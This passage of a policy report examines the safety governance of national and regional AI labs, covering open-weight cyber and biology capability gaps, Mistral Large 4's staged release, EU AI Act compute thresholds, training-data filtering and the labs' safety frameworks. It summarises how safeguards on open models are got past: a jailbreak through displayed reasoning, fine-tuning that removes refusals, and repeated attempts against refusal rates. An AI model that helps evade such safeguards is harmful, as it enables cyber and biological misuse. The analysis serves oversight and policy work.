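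Apertus is a mundane example of the difficulty. Because people can demand that a developer delete their personal data, the Apertus developers advise users to check for an updated output filter every six months. A hosted service could install such a filter for all its users at once, but the Apertus team has to rely on users to keep checking for updates and installing them.

Publishing more information can also make safeguards easier to evade. Soon after K2 Think came out, a security researcher got past its safeguards with the help of the reasoning it displayed to users. But hiding that reasoning would have made it harder for honest users to check how the model reached an answer.

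### How far open models trail in dangerous skills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models' cyber abilities in 2026. It found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, performed about as well on narrow tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated networks, which require long sequences of actions, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. It also found that open models were much cheaper to run and that users could easily bypass their safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

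Other testers broadly agree. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly behind the best closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reaches a similar figure for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, using a version of Epoch's index built from cyber tests.

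*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. If open models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, an open model will be able to do the same between March and June 2027. Until then, defenders can use the closed models to find and fix the weaknesses that an open one would expose.

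There is less public evidence on biology, partly because testers keep their questions and results confidential. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a French non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only months behind the frontier in biology as well as cyber, and that the model refused none of the hazardous tasks. Making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill, so a high score on such tests doesn't mean a novice could make one. But a few months' warning helps less in biology than in cyber, because a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute.

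All the open models in these comparisons are Chinese, so a regional champion that releases a weaker model adds little to what is already available. A champion would make a clear difference if it released a better model than the best Chinese one, as the Commission hopes EUROPA will, or if Chinese labs stopped releasing open models.

### What attackers have done with open models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency blamed the wide availability of automated hacking tools, combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones. Security professionals had designed the tools to test their clients' defences, but criminals and state-backed groups now use one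 of them, which was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

The NCSC found that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, but did so faster, more cheaply and more persistently. Good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them, and the tools were noisy enough for defenders to detect. This is good evidence that AI is helping attackers, but weaker evidence that open models in particular are, because the agency did not separate their effect from that of resold access. Martin's account also does not connect any regional champion's model to an attack.

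Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on Ai2's OLMo models, argued in early October that fears about open models were exaggerated. He judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the cyber ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had alarmed governments in April. He also thought that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released. He expected open models to speed up existing trends in cybercrime without causing a sudden jump in risk.

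A wave of serious software flaws then came to light, including the PHP flaws that led the BBC and others to restrict access to their sites. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by the argument but admits he is nervous about it. He cites an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find a Firefox flaw that could expose a user's files. An attacker would still have had to lure people to a malicious website. Several things have to go wrong before a discovery causes harm, and defenders can prevent any of them.

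Open models have also helped defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. But SaferAI's Henry Papadatos, quoted in The Next Web, argues that attackers adapt more quickly, since a hospital can't change its defences in a week the way a ransomware gang can change its tactics. The NCSC's David Chismon also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable. Lambert's evidence covers only a few months, when software companies worked unusually hard to fix flaws. It doesn't show what would happen if a hospital's old systems had to withstand the same attention for years.

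### The release of Mistral Large 4

Mistral's Large 4 is the best recent example of how a champion releases a model with strong cyber skills. Mistral offered it as a hosted preview on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, it gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version with less moderation and more cyber capability so they could look for problems. It released the weights on 29 October, 23 days after the preview.

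*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral trained the model for three more weeks after previewing it, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. On one test of command-line work, the score rose from 28 to 41 per cent. Partners who tested the preview in early October therefore tested a noticeably weaker model than the one Mistral released. This would matter less for a hosted model, because the developer could keep testing and adjust the safeguards later. When a developer plans to make the weights public, the final version needs the most thorough testing, but in this case it had the least time for it.

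Mistral reports that the final model refused 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, refused 94 per cent. These figures come from three public collections of harmful prompts. Even without fine-tuning, a persistent user could do better than the remaining 3.4 per cent suggests. If each attempt had an independent 3.4 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

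1 − 0.966^20 ≈ 50%.

Attempts at the same request are not really independent, so this is only a rough guide. Twenty malicious requests in a row might attract attention on a hosted service, but nobody would see them on a private copy. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) points out that none of Mistral's refusal figures measures what happens after someone trains the safeguards away.

Mistral disclosed that it had seen some cyber misuse in the preview's live traffic and was adjusting its safeguards. This is a benefit of starting with a hosted version, since real users try things testers don't think of. But later adjustments will apply only to people who use Mistral's service or download an updated version, and someone misusing the October weights has no reason to update.

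Independent tests confirm that Mistral Large 4 is good at security work. It scored 51 per cent on the Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis, which covers finding, reproducing and fixing software flaws. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) concludes that these tests support Mistral's cyber claims but expose weaknesses in the model's programming. In Mistral's own chart of the Cyber Index, two Chinese open models score slightly higher, at 56 and 57 per cent, and GLM-5.3 scores much lower, at 36. But Epoch's cyber index ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models, so the order depends heavily on the tasks and on how often each model refuses them.

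Large 4 is less impressive overall. Maier reports that the released version scored 26 on the Artificial Analysis general index, tenth among the 23 models compared. Together, these results suggest that publishing Large 4 added only a little to what attackers could already download. Mistral was fortunate, because 23 days would have been a short time to prepare for a model that really was ahead of every other open one.

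### When the EU's open-source exemption lapses

The EU's AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, is exempt from both duties but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

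The exemption lapses when a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model above the 10^25 threshold. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report major incidents, and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue to the Commission that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a capable model below the threshold.

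For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the training computation:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from its error. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this calculation. Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, most of them divided among 128 "experts", but uses only 49 billion for each token.

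Apertus's larger version has 70 billion parameters, all active, and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24.

This is about two-thirds of the threshold. The table gives the same estimate for other models. Where a developer has not disclosed the number of tokens, the table shows how many the model would need to reach 10^25.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations, or tokens needed to reach 10^25 |
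|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 39 billion | Undisclosed | 43 trillion tokens |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | Undisclosed | 34 trillion tokens |
| EUROPA, if all 400 billion are active | 400 billion | Not yet known | 4.2 trillion tokens |
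| EUROPA, if a tenth are active | 40 billion | Not yet known | 42 trillion tokens |

Mistral gives the number of active parameters for Large 3 but not the number of training tokens, so outsiders can't tell whether the model passed the 10^25 threshold. For Large 4, training compute can also be estimated from the chips. The earlier figure of 1.6 × 10^25 assumed that they ran at a third of their peak speed. Any speed above about a fifth of peak would put the total over 10^25, so Large 4 is probably above the threshold, but not by much.

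Large 4 may have lost the exemption anyway because of its licence. According to Maier, any company that wants to offer the model as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences with such restrictions from the exemption. So Mistral probably owes regulators the documentation even if training the model took less computation than estimated.

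EUROPA's computing award allows a similar estimate. EuroHPC's JUPITER, Leonardo, LUMI and MareNostrum 5 machines can together perform about 3.7 × 10^19 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If the consortium gets 2.5 per cent of that for a year and runs at a third of peak speed, it will have

0.025 × 3.7 × 10^19 × 3.15 × 10^7 × 1/3 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations.

The award almost exactly matches the threshold. Newer machines or better efficiency would take EUROPA over it, while failed runs or a smaller share would keep it below. The consortium could therefore stay under the threshold by training slightly less. It would have a reason to, since crossing the threshold would add safety duties to its obligation to publish.

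The threshold is also a poor measure of danger. DeepSeek's R1, the open model that most alarmed Washington in early 2025, was built on V3, which had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the computation that triggers the EU's stricter rules. As training methods improve, more hazardous models will fall below the threshold, and the Commission will have to rely on its power to designate them individually.

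A lab may still publish the weights of a model that passes the threshold, but it must assess and reduce the risks. Some of the usual ways of reducing them, such as monitoring users, are unavailable once the weights are public, and protecting the model from theft becomes pointless. The law therefore depends mostly on what the developer does before release.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

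A developer could keep a model from learning dangerous things by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project involving the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed text that could help someone make biological weapons. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, then a small language model to decide which of those to drop. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training computation.

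The filtered models did little better than chance on questions about dangerous biology, while their general performance stayed about the same. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after training.

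Filtering hazardous material out of training data is one of the few safeguards that still works reasonably well after a model is openly released. Refusal training teaches a model not to answer but leaves the knowledge in place, so a little fine-tuning can expose it, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning. Still, 300 million tokens of fine-tuning is only about 0.05 per cent of the text the models originally trained on, and a well-resourced group could use more.

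The filtered models could also use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, where a search engine might put it. Adding a second safeguard after training helped against this, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents defeated every defence in the study, so filtering protects best against people who don't know what to look for.

Later work suggests that the method can improve. Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In their tests, filtering became more effective as models grew. With filtering, their largest model would have needed about 7,000 times as much computation to learn the removed subject to the same level. That model was far smaller than Large 4, so a champion would need to repeat the test at its own scale.

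*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, which steers what the model learns about a dangerous subject into a particular set of parameters that the developer can delete before release. This tolerates labelling mistakes in the data better than ordinary filtering does. A public lab might use it to produce, from one training run, a complete model for vetted researchers and a reduced one for everyone else. The test model had only about 250 million parameters, so this too is some way from practical use.

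Removing hazardous knowledge from a model works better for biology than for cybersecurity. Writing most useful programs doesn't require detailed knowledge of biological viruses, so a developer can remove that knowledge with little effect on most customers. But finding flaws in software takes the same skills as writing and repairing it, so if Mistral removed those skills from Large 4, it would also remove the coding and security abilities it is selling.

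A fully open lab faces a further problem, because its duty to publish can undo the filter. If it publishes the original dataset with the filtering code, anyone can identify the documents the code removed and train a model on them to restore the knowledge. If the filter removes 0.1 per cent of a 15-trillion-token dataset, those documents contain 15 billion tokens, 50 times as many as the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used. Most would be harmless science removed by mistake, but an attacker could sort through them more easily than through the whole internet.

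Publishing only the filtered dataset is safer but doesn't completely solve the problem. Much of the text comes from public collections of web pages, so someone could compare the dataset with the originals to find what is missing. The lab could keep the list of terms and the removed documents secret and let approved researchers inspect them. Outsiders would then have to trust the lab about one part of the dataset, a small loss compared with Mistral's secrecy about its entire dataset.

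The conflict depends partly on what funders mean by "open". EU law requires only a summary of the training data. The Commission has promised an open-source EUROPA model, but its announcements don't specify what the consortium must release. If the Commission asked for open weights and a documented filter, EUROPA could keep the removed text private. If it required the complete dataset and code, it would rule out such filtering, one of the better safeguards available to an open model.

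Champions that start from someone else's model have less control over what their own models learn. The second SEA-LION and the first K2 Think inherited whatever their American and Chinese base models had learned. Their developers could try to suppress hazardous knowledge later, but fine-tuning reverses suppression more easily than it reverses other safeguards.

### Holding back the weights until tests are complete

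Staged release, in which a developer hosts a model before publishing its weights, gives testers and defenders some time. Mistral allowed 23 days for Large 4. A 90-day stage would be more useful, especially if the developer stopped changing the model halfway through. The commercial cost would be modest, because the leaders would gain only about 3.5 points during the delay and Mistral's customers could use the hosted version in the meantime. The delay would be harder on customers, such as an army, that chose Mistral because they don't want to send it their data. Mistral could give them the weights early under contract.

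A fixed delay works badly if the tests find something alarming, because a developer that has promised the weights by a certain date will be under pressure to deliver. Özcan and colleagues instead propose tiered release, in which risk assessments determine how open a model should be. A model with no hazardous capability could be fully open, while a more dangerous one might be available only through a monitored service, or to approved institutions, until its developer could show that publishing it was safe.

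The tests would have to cover what a model could do after an attacker had modified it. OpenAI ran such tests before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. It fine-tuned the model to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and went ahead with the release after finding that even this version was weaker than o3, one of its closed models. A champion with much less money could ask a government institute to help. The British and American institutes already work together on such assessments, including *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). But governments haven't yet built a release process around this work. The White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk reportedly cover certain closed frontier models but no open ones.

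Setting the tiers is harder than running the tests. Developers usually want to compare a new model with the best open model already available, since attackers can use that one anyway. This comparison is fair for a single release, but developers can also use it to justify a long series of them. If five labs in turn each publish a model 3 points better than the last, each adds little, but together they move open models forward by 15 points, which is more than a year of frontier progress. A fixed limit on hazardous capability would prevent this, but it would also require a champion to hold back a model when a Chinese lab had already published an equally dangerous one.

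A champion might reasonably refuse a fixed limit on cyber skills, since defenders benefit from the same model and stronger open models already exist. The case for a fixed limit is stronger in biology, because the benefits of releasing weapons knowledge are small and the damage from one misuse could be enormous. EUROPA would be a good place to try such a limit, because the Commission controls the consortium's computing time and could make the final release depend on tests by an independent institute. The Commission would have to agree the terms before the model was ready, while a delay would still do little harm.

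## What charters, safety frameworks and funding terms commit the labs to

A promise to hold back a dangerous model is more reliable if someone outside the lab can enforce it. Regional champions can make such promises in their founding documents, safety frameworks or funding agreements. Founding documents are hard to change but rarely mention AI risks. Safety frameworks are more specific, but a lab can usually rewrite its own. A funder can set specific terms and stop paying if the lab breaks them, though few governments seem to have used this power for safety.

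### The promise made in Seoul

Most safety frameworks exist because of the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which Mistral and several other champions promised to hold back models with intolerable risks. The signatories also agreed to publish safety frameworks, including their risk thresholds, before the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary and include no penalties, and no official body checks whether the companies keep them.

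According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, 16 companies signed at first and four joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, including G42, Cohere and Naver. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not, among them Mistral and TII. An earlier edition of METR's report (2025) notes that the remaining two, IBM and Samsung, had published similar documents.

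Naver's framework was dated 17 June 2024, less than a month after the Seoul summit. G42 published one on 6 February 2025, and Cohere followed on 11 February, the last day of the Paris summit. Naver replaced its framework in July 2026.

Mistral does not appear to have published a framework since the count. This is the most serious gap, because Mistral has the most capable models of any champion and has just released one with strong cyber capabilities. LawZero did not exist when the companies signed, and neither Ai2 nor the Swiss universities behind Apertus took part.

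### Cohere's bright line

In its safety framework, Cohere rates harms by how likely and how severe they would be for the businesses that buy its models. The framework covers malicious use, such as writing malware, and harm in ordinary use, such as a summary of job applications that disadvantages one group. Cohere considers discrimination in hiring likely, but it considers malware unlikely because companies already control how their staff use software.

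Cohere sets no thresholds for catastrophic risks, arguing that research on these risks is immature and that studies of biological risk don't systematically compare AI models with other sources of information, such as the internet. This reading of the evidence was defensible in February 2025, but it is harder to defend for cyberattacks now that AISI has measured how far AI models can get through simulated networks.

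Before releasing a model, Cohere checks for "no significant regressions" from its earlier models, and calls this its "bright line". This test can miss the added risk from a more capable model. Suppose an old model answers 5 per cent of requests for malware, and a tenth of those answers work. If a new model also answers 5 per cent but half of its answers work, the refusal rate is unchanged, but the share of requests that produce working malware rises from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent.

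Cohere's reliance on its customers' controls is also risky because the company has published the weights of several models, including Command A, for researchers to download. Those controls don't protect against someone running a downloaded model at home.

Independent specialists try to break into Cohere's software before major releases. This helps protect customers' data, but it doesn't measure how much the model could help someone attack other systems. Cohere's chief scientist makes the final decision on release, and nobody outside the company has to agree.

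### Naver's change of direction

Naver's original framework came closer to what the companies had promised in Seoul. It covered misuse, such as for biochemical weapons, and "loss of control", which it defined as AI severely disempowering humanity. Naver aimed to check its most advanced models for loss of control every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. It would withhold a model that needed more safeguards, and would not deploy a high-risk model built for a special purpose. But it didn't specify which quarterly results would count as alarming.

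Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) deals mainly with services that can combine several models, such as Naver's shopping agent. Naver classifies risks by who could suffer (users, society or the AI service ecosystem) and what they could lose (physical safety, economic value or fair treatment). It then rates each service's impact as high or low. A high-impact service in a sensitive field needs an assessment before launch and more testing afterwards.

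Naver's new framework has no category for loss of control, no capability level that triggers action, and no rule for withholding a service that fails its assessment. Naver hasn't said whether the quarterly checks continue. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would still count as a threat to society's physical safety, but the framework doesn't require anyone to test for that ability.

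Naver has a reasonable explanation for part of this. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reports the company's view that making a single model safe is no longer enough when tens of millions of people use services built from several models. A company that puts AI into search and shopping is also more likely to harm people through a faulty agent than through a runaway model. Naver has set up an AI Safety Center and given its board the final say on AI safety, a stronger arrangement than Cohere's. But it could have added rules for services while keeping and improving its rules for models.

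### A G42 model that crosses the cyber threshold

G42 wrote the most detailed framework of the three, with help from METR and SaferAI. It names two hazardous capabilities, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. A model crosses the cyber threshold if it can automate powerful attacks "in a way that could cause critical damage". Suppose G42 trains a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Using the terms that METR quotes, with invented test results, the process would go roughly like this:

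1. G42 compares the model with another developer's model that testers have found to be definitely below the threshold. If G42's model had scored lower on the relevant tests, G42 would presume it was safe. But the other model solves 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and G42's solves 55 per cent, so G42 has to look more closely.
2. Testers try to bring out the model's full ability by fine-tuning it, giving it software tools and overcoming its refusals. Without this help, the model breaks into 2 of 20 simulated networks. With it, the model breaks into 9.
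3. G42 decides whether 9 out of 20 is enough to cross the threshold. The threshold has no number attached, so this is a matter of judgement. The Frontier AI Governance Board, made up of four senior staff, reviews the risk assessment. Suppose it concludes that the model has crossed the threshold.
4. G42 must add safeguards before deploying the model. They probably have to reach the second of four levels, since G42 gives the third level as an example of what a later, more advanced threshold would require. At the second level, even a determined user should not be able to reliably make the model automate powerful attacks. G42 lists real-time monitoring and prompt filters among the measures. If they don't work well enough, G42 must restrict deployment, perhaps to vetted security companies.
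5. G42 must also protect the weights so well that criminals or state-sponsored hackers would be highly unlikely to steal them. If it can't, it must pause "further capabilities development of the model".
6. G42 then updates the framework with a more advanced threshold. The Governance Board proposes the change, and the Executive Leadership Committee approves it.

This is a real duty to stop, and it would also prevent G42 from releasing the weights. G42 lists open release as an option only at the lowest security level, for models with no significant security risk. The published terms for EUROPA include no such limit.

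However, the required pause covers only the model in question, so G42 could argue that it was free to train a stronger successor. Anthropic's May 2025 framework, since replaced, was stricter. It barred the company from training any model of comparable or greater capability until its security was good enough.

The larger weakness is that G42 enforces its own rules. An outside reviewer examines the framework every year, and G42 has promised annual transparency reports, but the process gives no outsider the power to block a release. The Governance Board investigates possible breaches and refers serious ones to the same committee that approves changes to the framework. That committee could therefore relax a rule before it became inconvenient. The UAE government may not be an independent check either, since its national security adviser chairs G42.

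### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0 per cent, for not mentioning it, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. Frameworks lost marks for vague phrases such as "may consider". One researcher first scored three of the headings and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more researchers then reviewed all the scores.

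| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median of all 12 | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |

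G42 came third even though its models are much weaker than Google's. Writing a good framework costs very little compared with training a good model, so a champion can match the leaders' frameworks long before it matches their technology. G42's lead over Google depends entirely on the governance heading, without which Google would average about 23 per cent and G42 about 20.

SaferAI also helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, but a framework written with advice from its future assessors can be expected to score fairly well.

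The leaders' scores are low because the standard is deliberately demanding. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. All 12 did badly at defining how much risk they would accept, and almost none had a process for finding risks nobody had thought of yet.

The scores measure only what companies have written, so a careless lab with a long document can outscore a careful lab with a short one. The criteria also don't measure whether a company has set its thresholds at sensible levels. Naver's score is for its 2024 framework. The 2026 version would probably lose marks for no longer covering loss of control and gain some for its new safety centre.

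### What signing the EU's Code of Practice adds

Mistral may have no public framework, but it has signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission also lists Cohere and Domyn, which leads EUROPA, as signatories. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that regulators presume a company that follows the Code is complying with the relevant parts of the AI Act. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find its own way to show that it meets them.

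The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which probably include Mistral's Large 4. It requires a developer to write a safety framework and to:

- assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation
- define measurable levels of risk in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached
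- continue developing, selling or using the model only if its risks are acceptable
- test the model with methods that bring out its full abilities
- use safeguards that stand up to attack, taking into account how it releases the model
- send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and update it at least every six months for its most capable ones
- report serious incidents, within two days if the model has caused severe disruption to critical infrastructure.

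The rule on safeguards matters most for open-weight models. The Code mentions attacks by fine-tuning, which anyone can carry out on published weights. Large 4's high refusal rate alone is therefore not enough, and Mistral has to show either that the model's safeguards survive such attacks or that the model would be acceptably safe without them.

The developer still decides which risks are acceptable, but it must justify that decision to a regulator. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is half a per cent of what Mistral raised in September. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost Mistral much more than a fine but would not affect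 copies that people had already downloaded.

Outsiders may never see Mistral's framework. The AI Office gets the full version, but the Code requires a public summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the company can leave out commercial secrets. Mistral may have written a good framework that only regulators can read, which could satisfy EU law but would not keep the promise to publish that it made in Seoul. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but Mistral is probably too small to be covered.

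The table compares the champions' current frameworks with the Code.

| | G42 | Cohere | Naver 2.0 | EU Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named risks | Biological threats, offensive cybersecurity | Malicious use, harmful outputs | Harm to physical safety, economic value or fair treatment | Four risks, from weapons to manipulation |
| Thresholds | Described in words | No significant regression from earlier models | High or low impact, described in words | Measurable levels set by the developer |
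| Duty to stop | Restrict deployment or pause the model's development | Fix regressions before release | None stated | Continue only if risks are acceptable |
| Outside testing | Annual external review | Security tests before major releases | Advice from outside experts | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Publication | Framework, annual transparency report | Framework, model documentation | Framework, regular progress reports | Full version for the regulator, public summary if necessary |
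| Who may amend | Executive Leadership Committee | Not stated | Not stated | The developer, which must inform the AI Office |
| After a breach | Internal investigation | Not stated | Not stated | Fines or restrictions under the AI Act |

### What the founding documents protect

LawZero's non-profit status makes a change of purpose less tempting but doesn't rule it out. Under Canadian federal law, a non-profit must state its purpose in its articles, and its members can change it by a two-thirds vote. In some non-profits the directors are the only members, so the board can change the purpose alone. If LawZero has this structure, its independence depends largely on who chooses the directors.

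In January 2026 LawZero announced a board chaired by Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation. Its members include Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Canada and Germany have since promised most of LawZero's funding. If the deal gave them board seats or a veto, that could affect LawZero's work more than its legal form does.

Ai2 is an American charity, so US law forbids it to pay profits to insiders and, if it closes, requires its assets to go to another charitable or public purpose. These rules keep the money in public-interest work, but they don't require Ai2 to test its models for hazardous capabilities. They also don't guarantee that a charity keeps its original structure. OpenAI began as a non-profit. After a reorganisation in October 2025, the non-profit held about a quarter of the company's shares but could still appoint the company's board. The attorneys general of Delaware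 and California obtained safety commitments before they allowed the change.

The "Swiss AI Charter" for Apertus is a set of principles for the model's answers rather than a founding document. The principles are based on Swiss values such as neutrality and consensus. The developers had another AI model use the charter to score possible answers to controversial questions, then trained Apertus to prefer those with high scores. The charter may make Apertus more even-handed about a referendum, but it doesn't oblige EPFL or ETH Zurich to withhold a dangerous model. The universities operate under a federal law on teaching and research, and the Swiss government appoints the board that oversees them. No investor could buy them, but Parliament could change their purpose.

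TII is part of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council. The government can change TII's aims or stop a release at any time, without needing a published rule. The licence for TII's recent Falcon models prohibits various harmful uses, but it binds the people who download the models, not TII.

Mistral is a French simplified joint-stock company, a form that gives shareholders great freedom to decide who controls the business. French law requires all companies to consider the social and environmental effects of what they do, but outsiders have little power to enforce this. A company can make a stronger commitment by becoming a *société à mission*, which must write a public-interest purpose into its statutes, set up a committee to monitor progress towards it, and have an independent body check that progress. Mistral does not describe itself as a *société à mission*. Cohere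 and Naver are also ordinary companies, so their shareholders can choose new directors who care less about safety.

### Conditions attached to the money

Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 came with unusually strong conditions. The companies gave the US and Emirati governments binding assurances about developing AI securely and responsibly, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The US government mainly wanted to keep American technology away from China, so the assurances probably do more to prevent theft than to stop G42 from training a dangerous model.

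South Korea's science ministry has shown that a government can enforce its terms. In January 2026 it dropped Naver's team from the national programme because the team's model contained a component from Alibaba. The team's overall scores were good enough to continue, but the ministry wanted models that South Korean companies had developed independently. The ministry could likewise exclude a team that failed a safety test.

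Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, has a similar opportunity. SPRIND's *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025) sets out a plan to create at least three European frontier labs within five to seven years. SPRIND's *The Vision* (2026) describes the first part, the Next Frontier AI Challenge, which provides €125 million over 24 months:

| Stage | Teams, at most | Most each team can receive | Total |
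|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| 2 | 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| 3 | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

A team that reaches the end can receive €26.5 million, less than 1 per cent of Mistral's September funding. SPRIND expects each winner to be able to raise €1 billion.

Neither announcement includes a safety condition. SPRIND wants methods that could "fundamentally surpass" today's systems, and excludes gradual improvements to existing designs. After each stage, a jury of researchers, investors and people who have worked at frontier labs decides which teams continue. Any binding safety terms would be in the agreement that participants sign.

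A team with €3 million is unlikely to build anything hazardous, so SPRIND has little reason to burden it with safety rules. It has more reason by the last stage, when the three remaining teams are supposed to be close to becoming frontier labs. SPRIND could withhold the final €15.5 million until a team has published a safety framework and let outsiders test its model. It would be wise to do this before the money runs out, because SPRIND takes no shares in the teams and will have little influence over a winner that goes on to raise €1 billion.

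### When a lab can reasonably stay silent

A lab whose models can't do serious damage doesn't need detailed plans for models that can. METR has written a template policy for labs behind the frontier that relies on cheap checks at first. A lab can consider a model safe from catastrophic risks if the model meets three conditions:

- Its general ability is below a set level, such as the frontier of early 2024.
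- It scores well below that frontier, and well below human experts, on inexpensive tests of dangerous skills.
- It has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

A model that fails any of these checks needs more thorough testing, and possibly stronger safeguards.

Epoch's index roughly shows which champions would pass the check on general ability. TII's Falcon-180B was well below GPT-4, the best model in February 2024, so TII had little need for a detailed framework when it signed the Seoul commitments. Apertus has no score on the index but is probably also below GPT-4. Mistral's Large 2 exceeded GPT-4's score in July 2024, and its Medium 3.5 is now far above it.

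METR gives early 2024 only as an example. A lab could fairly choose a later date, because models from that time have not led to a catastrophe. But it would be hard to choose a date late enough to excuse Mistral, given Large 4's cyber skills. LawZero has had less to explain because it has not released a model. Before it sells its first products in 2027, it should publish rules on who can use its Predictor and how it will protect the system from theft.

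A page or two would be enough for a small lab. It could list the tests the lab runs, the latest results, and the score at which the lab would do more. Outsiders could then see when the lab's models had become capable enough to need a full framework.

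## How champions change their governments' rules

Unlike a safety framework, a law can bind a lab against its will. But a government that has put money and prestige into a lab has a reason to go easy on it. Even a champion too weak to put competitive pressure on the leading labs could therefore make them less safe, because if France or Germany weakens a rule to help Mistral, the rule is also weaker for OpenAI and Google.

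### The dispute over foundation models

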